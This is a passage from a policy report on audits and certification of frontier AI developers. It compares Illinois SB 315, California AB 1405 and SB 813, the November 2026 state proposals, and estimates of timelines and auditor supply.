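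Certifying the organisation therefore makes more sense, as long as the certificate also specifies what must happen at each model release. Brundage and colleagues suggest thorough periodic audits of things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the settings that change from day to day. Conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, even before the three years were over.

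METR has tried assessing companies instead of individual models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company has just released a model. METR could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval, so a certifier would need stronger publication rights.

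An organisation can also change quickly. If Anthropic really was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was doing more of the work, an auditor who returned after 12 months might find AI doing checks that employees did at the time of the last visit. A company could report such changes to its certifier, as product manufacturers must report any change that may affect conformity. The certifier could then bring forward its next visit, or suspend the certificate until it had reviewed the change.

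## Laws on who may audit frontier AI, and whether their dates can be met

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access voluntarily and can withdraw it. In 2026, American states began to put audits of frontier AI into law. Illinois requires an audit but sets up no licence or register for auditors. California is setting up a register and a form of state approval for auditors, but does not require an audit.

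| Measure | What an auditor examines | Who may audit | Against what | From when | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | Auditors need no state licence or registration | – | Yearly from 2028 | The audit is compulsory |
| California AB 1405 | Controls and processes that a company needs in order to comply with state law | Registered auditors | "Widely recognized industry standards", where suitable ones exist | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 | No audit required, but unregistered auditors may not offer one |
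| California SB 813 | The risks of an AI system or model | Independent verification organizations (IVOs) designated by the state | Methods that the IVO proposes when it applies | Criteria for IVOs due in 2027; no date for the first designation | No audit required, but an audit can count in a lawsuit |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Models during training, development and use | Licensed IVOs, perhaps assigned by the state | Baseline standards set by the state | – | None unless the legislature acts |

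### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois and New York both have laws similar to SB 53, the California law that makes frontier companies publish safety frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring them. Illinois goes further than SB 53 by requiring yearly audits from 2028. California had considered requiring audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

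Illinois does not license or register frontier AI auditors, so no state body checks their competence or conflicts of interest before they begin work. The EU's audits of online platforms started in much the same way. Licensing would not solve the whole problem. In Gujarat, certified auditors still filed false reports for the factories that paid them.

If an Illinois company writes its own framework, as in California, the audit can also be only as strict as that framework.

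### California registers auditors

AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a company followed its SB 53 framework seems to qualify, because SB 53 requires companies to comply with their frameworks. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon might not qualify unless the test was part of such a check. Some embedded evaluators may therefore not need to register.

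To register, an auditor gives its contact details, lists its accreditations, describes its services in up to 500 words and submits a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and explain any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law does not require the agency to check the auditor's competence first, so registration is closer to joining the Safe Harbor list than to accreditation. Registered auditors must show their number in advertisements, which some clients could mistake for approval. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement, but companies in Safe Harbor falsely claimed official certification.

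The independence rules have more substance:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count by itself.
- It may not audit a system or control that it materially designed, developed or ran for the client.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
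- The people doing the audit may not look for a job with the client while the audit is under way.

The second rule could affect Apollo Research, which helped OpenAI develop a way of training models not to scheme. If Apollo's assessment of OpenAI counted as a covered audit, Apollo might have to let someone else assess that method. The fourth rule is weaker than in earlier drafts, which barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted law, an auditor can start discussing a job as soon as the audit ends.

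The auditor must give the company a report on the results, any deficiencies and possible remedies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The report must also describe material gaps in the evidence or access. That description would help a reader judge a redacted audit, but the law does not require the auditor to publish the report, nor does it give the auditor a right of access to the company's systems. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires both access and publication.

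Licensed accountants satisfy the independence and reporting rules if they follow their own professional standards and the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must refer the case to the California Board of Accountancy. For other auditors, the agency can investigate complaints itself and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. The separate route for accountants makes it easy for large accountancy firms to enter the market. Those firms also did most of the DSA audits, in which they seldom tested the platforms' algorithms.

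### California designates a smaller group

SB 813, signed the same day, creates a voluntary second tier for auditors with expertise in assessing AI risk. Earlier versions would have given certified companies much stronger legal protection. According to the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill first made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators then reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Mondaq considers that phrase unclear but thinks it could lead courts to treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

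It is also unclear which standards a court would use. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a version of the bill that would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety. Fathom, the non-profit that promotes IVOs, sponsored that version, and technology trade associations opposed it. The enacted law has no commission. It requires the Government Operations Agency to identify and consider existing standards while it writes criteria for auditors, and to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The agency could therefore comply with the law without setting a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

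The original deadline for the criteria, the application requirements and the procedures for suspending an IVO was 1 January 2028. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO, although The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the state must certify IVOs by 1 January 2028.

An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company, which could be hard to judge. For example, when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack, according to The Next Web. METR took no fee, but it could not have done the same analysis without the company it was investigating.

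### Newsom's order and the November proposals

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. The Government Operations Agency must now publish its criteria and procedures for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than originally required. A Mondaq article gives two dates for the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. December is more likely, because it appears in the article's list of deadlines and fits its statement that some dates moved by about a year. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in January 2029.

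The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to place IVOs inside frontier companies and have outsiders verify the companies' safety frameworks. The agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had proposed licensing private AI regulators in 2023. Unsurprisingly, the report favours licensed verifiers, though the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names three other experts with different backgrounds.

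The report recommends compulsory independent assessment throughout a model's training, development and use. California would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn these standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that was no longer independent or competent enough.

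Unredacted findings would do much to solve the problem with METR's reviews of Anthropic, in which readers have to trust conclusions drawn from evidence they can't see. A regulator could at least read the evidence on the public's behalf. The plan to let IVOs write the tests is less convincing. Unless the state compares their tests, one IVO could use an easier test than another for the same standard, and companies would have a reason to prefer the IVO with the easier test.

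To address this, the panel suggests the state consider assigning auditors itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. Assignment was one part of the reform that made audits in Gujarat more honest, but it would be harder in frontier AI because there are few auditors and many have worked with the companies. The state could easily find only one or two qualified teams without a conflict of interest.

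The panel also suggests a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, California's planned public computing service. This might work against the other proposals. Thorough audits, which the state should want, cost more, so the surcharge would add most to their price. It would raise nothing from an assessor like METR that takes no fee.

The proposals have no legal force yet, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters, but did not mention audits in that promise. Speaking for Anthropic, its global affairs chief, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. He had helped write the Carnegie report before joining the company.

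### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has an audit clause, but Congress had passed no audit requirement by mid-November 2026, and bills can change a great deal before becoming law, as SB 813 did. MLex (2026) mentions bipartisan legislation that Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July. It also quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects California's laws to encourage other states and possibly Congress, and predicts that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". In California and Illinois, though, 2027 will mostly be spent writing rules, and Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028.

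The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI can present its agreements with four evaluators as progress under the accord, although none of these agreements amounts to an audit of the whole company.

In principle, a company that publicly promised an audit and didn't have one done might face an FTC case for deception, as Safe Harbor members could. But the president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so enforcement could depend on how strongly the White House still supports the accord.

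### Which stages are missing

None of the American measures has all four of the stages that earlier schemes went through.

| Stage | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | How long it took elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for the company or model | No agreed limit on risk | Relies on existing standards | No limit on risk required | About 5 to 6.5 years from adoption in the GDPR, EUCC and CMMC; already in the law for medical devices |
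| Rules for assessors | No licence or register | In the law | Due by May 2027 | About 5 years for EUCC and CMMC; a common European procedure took about 8 under the GDPR |
| Approval of assessors | None planned | Registration without an examination, probably from December 2027 | No date | 9 to 20 months after the criteria were ready |
| First assessments | From 2028 | None required | None required | EUCC certificates came 5 weeks after they became possible; most medical-device certificates take 13 to 18 months |

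The FRONTIER Act must become law before any of its stages can begin. Companies can hire auditors under the White House Accord immediately, but no public body accredits those auditors.

The range for approving assessors runs from the 9 months or so that the first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier took to gain accreditation to the 20 months between approved criteria and the first European seal under the GDPR. If California publishes its IVO criteria on 1 May 2027 and takes as long, it would designate the first IVO between

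May 2027 + 9 months = February 2028

and

May 2027 + 20 months = January 2029

These dates are extrapolations and do not appear in any law or official plan. One state agency might move faster than European authorities that had to agree with each other, or more slowly because it has never approved an AI auditor. Without Newsom's order, the same calculation would start in January 2028 and give a range from October 2028 to September 2029.

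Illinois can probably meet its date because its law leaves out the slowest stages. The first DSA audit reports came out 25 months after that law's adoption. SB 315 was law by September 2026, so at the same pace its first audit reports would come out by October 2028. They might come sooner because the auditors can learn from the DSA reports and METR's reviews. But even if the audits are on time, they may be poor, as some of the first DSA audits were.

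The panel's proposals would take longest because they include state standards and licences. Suppose California enacts them in September 2027. If legislators put the criteria into the law, as the EU did for medical devices, the first assessment by a licensed IVO might follow 21 to 33 months later, between June 2029 and June 2030. If an agency has to write the criteria and takes as long as the EU and the US Defense Department did, the criteria alone would not be ready until about mid-2032. Both estimates assume that earlier schemes are a fair guide. Pressure after the Hugging Face attack might speed up the process, but the medical-device reform took years despite the breast-implant scandal.

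### Few companies, but few auditors

Frontier AI has one large advantage over medical devices and defence contracting, which is that very few companies need an audit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve published safety frameworks in 2025. Some of those twelve companies may be too small for the American laws, so twelve is a generous estimate. Apollo's project at OpenAI takes six people four months. If a full audit took the same effort, one team could do three a year:

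12 audits ÷ 3 per team = 4 teams, or 24 people

At the recent pace of assessments, the Defense Department would have needed nearly 1,300 assessment organisations to cover its contractors. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI, so a queue for auditors should be much easier to avoid.

The number rises if auditors also have to examine every important new model. Suppose each company releases one every five months, as Anthropic roughly has with its Opus models:

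12 companies × (12 ÷ 5) releases ≈ 29 audits a year

29 ÷ 3 ≈ 10 teams, or about 60 people

Sixty people is a small profession, but they need to know how frontier companies train models, how to bring out abilities a model doesn't normally show, and how to notice when a log has been altered. People with these skills often work for the companies, have recently left them or hope to join them. AB 1405 rules out some of them for 12 months. METR and Apollo are each assessing OpenAI now, and METR also works at Anthropic, so losing one organisation to a conflict of interest could remove a large part of the market.

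Frontier AI has fewer experienced assessors than medical devices or the EU's cybersecurity scheme had when they started. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. They say acting early could lock in bad policy, but waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later.

The shortage of criteria is harder to fix than the shortage of people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 for compulsory outside tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other risks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he also wants the government to block or reverse a release that does not meet high safety standards, as it does for aircraft. Companies could arrange many of these tests soon,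 but there is still no agreement on what result is good enough, which an official would have to state when blocking a release.

The small number of companies makes it realistic to audit their procedures by 2028. It helps much less with certifying that a model's risk is acceptable, because hiring more auditors would not settle what counts as acceptable.

### What could be ready by 2028

Lawmakers have five interim designs to consider between waiting for a complete scheme and accepting any auditor, and each could deliver something by the end of 2028. The estimates in the table are inferences from the earlier schemes, not official forecasts.

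| Design | What it could deliver by the end of 2028 | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration first | A public list of auditors, their methods and their accreditations | A check on competence; a duty to hire an auditor |
| Provisional designation | A few temporarily approved evaluators, possibly by the end of 2027 | A settled way to judge their work |
| Phased duties | Yearly audits of the largest companies | Certainty that later phases will happen |
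| Audits of procedure before audits of risk | Reports on whether companies followed their frameworks | A judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Assessment by a public institute | Repeat tests of selected models | Yearly coverage of every company's practices |

California has already chosen to start with registration, the easiest design to deliver on time. A register gives employees of audit firms somewhere to report misconduct and lets clients compare auditors' methods. But the state learns about bad auditors mainly from complaints. Clients of a lenient auditor have little reason to complain, and the public may never see the audit report. Requiring auditors to file each report with the agency would make the register much more useful at little extra cost.

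The agency could grant provisional one-year designations to evaluators with a good record while it develops a full examination. Luxembourg's data protection authority aims to accredit a certifier within six months of its application. At that speed, a California evaluator that applied in May 2027 could have provisional status in November. SB 813 does not mention provisional status, so the agency might need clearer authority to grant it.

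The main danger is that a temporary approval becomes hard to withdraw. If three evaluators hold provisional status and one proves careless, removing it would cut the supply by a third. The agency could make withdrawal easier by having a second team repeat part of every provisional evaluator's work from the start, so the agency would have evidence before deciding on renewal. The panel's plan to give regulators unredacted findings would also help.

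**Phased duties.** A law could begin with the largest companies or the most serious risks and add others later. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers be required to hire a qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, then publish a review that includes whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. METR has already reviewed Anthropic in much this way, so Anthropic could plausibly meet the six-month deadline. Other companies might need longer, and a rule based on Anthropic's existing practice would benefit Anthropic.

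Later phases are easy to postpone, as the EU did with its rules for medical devices and high-risk AI systems, and the Defense Department did with its rules for contractors. Companies have less time to lobby against a phase that starts in 2028 than one that starts in 2030, so Illinois's early date could be an advantage even if the first audits are weak.

Procedural audits can start before anyone agrees on an acceptable level of risk. AB 1405's definition of a covered audit fits them well, and accountants or specialist evaluators could do them. If Illinois accepts a similar audit, one audit could serve both states. SB 813 already directs the agency to accept, where practicable, reports written for substantially similar requirements.

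This design works only if the frameworks contain commitments specific enough for a company to violate, so California would need to set minimum requirements for the frameworks before attempting full safety standards. Writing these requirements should take far less time than agreeing on an acceptable risk of catastrophe, because they specify what a company must decide and leave the decision to the company.

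**Assessment by a public institute.** A government institute doesn't depend on the company it tests for fees or future work, and lawmakers don't have to accredit it, but it does need a right of access to the company's models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims as gaps in UK regulation. The European Commission already has powers to access general-purpose models, but it isn't required to use them a set number of times a year.

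Australia is considering a combination of public and private assessors. Its government announced compulsory safety requirements on 10 November, with independent evaluation and a new regulator. A parliamentary committee then recommended evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia, which has few frontier companies, would then not need to build its own audit profession, but it would depend on the access that foreign companies gave to foreign institutes.

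The committee also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must disclose, although regulators could still investigate independently. That could make companies more candid about incidents. But if Australia applied the same protection to audit findings, the regulator would have to prove for itself that a company had broken its framework, even if an auditor had already found that it had.

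A public institute would probably do the most good by repeating a sample of private auditors' tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat. This would take far fewer staff than auditing every company, and private auditors would know that someone might check their work. California could use CalCompute for some of the analysis, so that the evaluators rely less on free credits from the companies. The institute would still need access to the models, which neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 gives it.
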